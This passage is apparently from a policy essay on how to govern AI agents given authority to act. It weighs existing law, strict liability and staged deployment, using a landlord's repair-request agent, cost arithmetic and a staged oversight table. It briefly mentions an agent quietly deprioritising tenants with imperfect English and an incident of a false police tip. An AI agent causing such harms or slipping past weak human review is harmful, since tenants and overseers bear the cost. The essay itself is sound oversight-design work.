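Those who would leave the matter to existing law can point out that ordinary rules on negligence and contract have dealt with railways, cars and websites. The UK drafters found that these rules cover most harm from AI too. Judges decide on real facts, so they don't have to guess which problems will matter, as a legislature does. The EU wrote detailed duties for high-risk systems and then postponed many of them before they applied. Relying on existing law also doesn't delay useful systems.

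Courts are a weak check because they can act only when somebody sues. Suppose an AI agent that handles repair requests ranks messages in imperfect English slightly too low, so that thousands of tenants wait an extra day. No tenant can see this from her own case, and none has lost enough to hire a lawyer. Slow harms may also come to light too late, since most claims in England lapse after six years. And while a court can award €800 for a ruined sofa, it cannot restore the family photographs that were on it.

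A second group would let organizations deploy agents freely but make liability strong enough to discipline them. A landlord that pays for all the damage has a strong reason to fix or drop a bad agent, and a better agent can spread without anyone's permission. ITWeb's *AI governance fuels boardroom tension* reports that 40% of respondents to a survey for the software company Veeam worried about personal liability. That worry may lead people to do more paperwork as easily as to take more care.

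This view can handle diffuse harms if a regulator or a group action can collect 10,000 losses of €20 in one claim. It works badly when the damage exceeds what the deployer owns or appears after the deployer has closed. It also depends more heavily than the other two views on the missing institutions, because nobody can hold a deployer liable when its identity is unknown and the agent's action went unrecorded. People who want to let others deploy freely therefore have an especially strong reason to ask for agent identities and logs.

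The remaining option is to widen delegation only as deployers meet stated conditions, much as medicines reach patients only after trials that start small. The argument is strongest where harm is irreversible, because neither a lawsuit nor a fine can undo it, and where deployers may come to depend on an agent, because it is much easier to hold the agent back while the clerks are still employed. The drawback is that delay can also cause harm. Each day the landlord's staff make 8 errors instead of the agent's 5, tenants suffer an extra €2,400 of damage.

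How long it is worth waiting depends on how quickly someone would notice a bad agent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the agent is as good as the vendor claims and a 10% chance that it will make 50 errors a day on real requests. A trial of 90 days, during which staff keep making the decisions, would settle the matter. The expected cost of waiting is

90% × €2,400 × 90 = €194,400.

If the landlord launches at once and the agent is bad, tenants suffer 42 more errors a day than with the staff, or €33,600 of extra damage. The expected cost of launching is therefore

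10% × €33,600 = €3,360 for each day before somebody notices.

Launching now and running the trial first are equally good choices if a problem would take about 58 days to notice. A landlord that reviews damage claims every week should therefore launch now, while one that might take six months to notice should run the trial. This assumes that the landlord can bring the staff back and that money is an adequate measure of the harm. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false police tip. Better incident reporting would let people adopt agents sooner, which those who favour speed seldom mention.

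None of the three has to apply to every task. Existing law is good enough for tasks like booking painters, but the case for conditions is much stronger where damage is lasting or slow to appear.

### From advice to unsupervised action

For the landlord, a staged scheme might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | It ranks every request, but a clerk decides before seeing the ranking | Over 11,000 requests it makes fewer costly errors than the clerks, and it passes all of 300 test messages about gas and live wires |
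| Supervised action | It answers tenants and orders jobs of up to €500, but a clerk must approve the 160 riskiest requests | Clerks catch at least 80% of planted errors, and staff can clear a full day's requests with the agent switched off |
| Unsupervised action | It acts alone within its limits, and staff audit samples | It keeps its permissions only while damage claims and test results stay within set bounds |

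About 11,000 requests are enough to tell an error rate of 5 in 1,000 from one of 8 in 1,000 roughly four times out of five. The landlord gets that many in 11 days, but then has to wait to see which flats flood. It should also test the agent on messages from the last hard frost, or the agent will pass only because the autumn was mild. If the agent passes on all 300 test messages, the landlord can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar messages. That may be enough for supervised action, where a clerk still sees the dangerous requests, but it is far too weak to justify letting the agent decide alone about gas. Gas requests might therefore stay supervised for years, while the agent might handle painting jobs alone after a month.

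The landlord also has to be able to move the agent back a stage. A new model version should repeat the tests before it handles live requests. Before restarting the agent after a serious failure, the landlord could replay the incident to verify that the new controls would have caught it, as the October practices call for.

Supervised action is the stage most likely to go wrong, because the clerks may come to approve everything. A six-month limit on this stage would be sensible. If the clerks still miss most planted errors by then, the agent should go back to only advising on the task until the landlord has a better check.

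Many companies admit to bypassing their own governance, so someone other than the people who want the launch has to judge the evidence. When the stakes are low, this could be the person who handles damage claims, as long as she can refuse to approve the launch. In EY's September survey, formal assurance reviews found problems in 92% of the organisations that used them, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment. EY sells such reviews, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

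The woman with four flats can't gather this evidence herself, because at one request a week, 11,000 requests would take her more than 200 years. She has to rely on results that the vendor pools from all its customers, so someone outside the vendor should check those results, including whether they come from the version she is using.

One model for such outsiders is in a draft House bill, which Cybersecurity Dive reports would require large AI developers to retain licensed "independent verification organisations" to audit whether they meet transparency rules. These verifiers wouldn't test a repairs agent, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may choose a lenient one. A liability insurer would have better incentives to test a repairs agent properly, because it would have to pay for harm done by agents it approves. But it would pay only for claims that succeed. If nine tenants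 in ten never recover anything, the insurer will approve agents that an impartial assessor would reject, so a public regulator should decide whether to approve agents that deal with gas, heating and other dangers to life.
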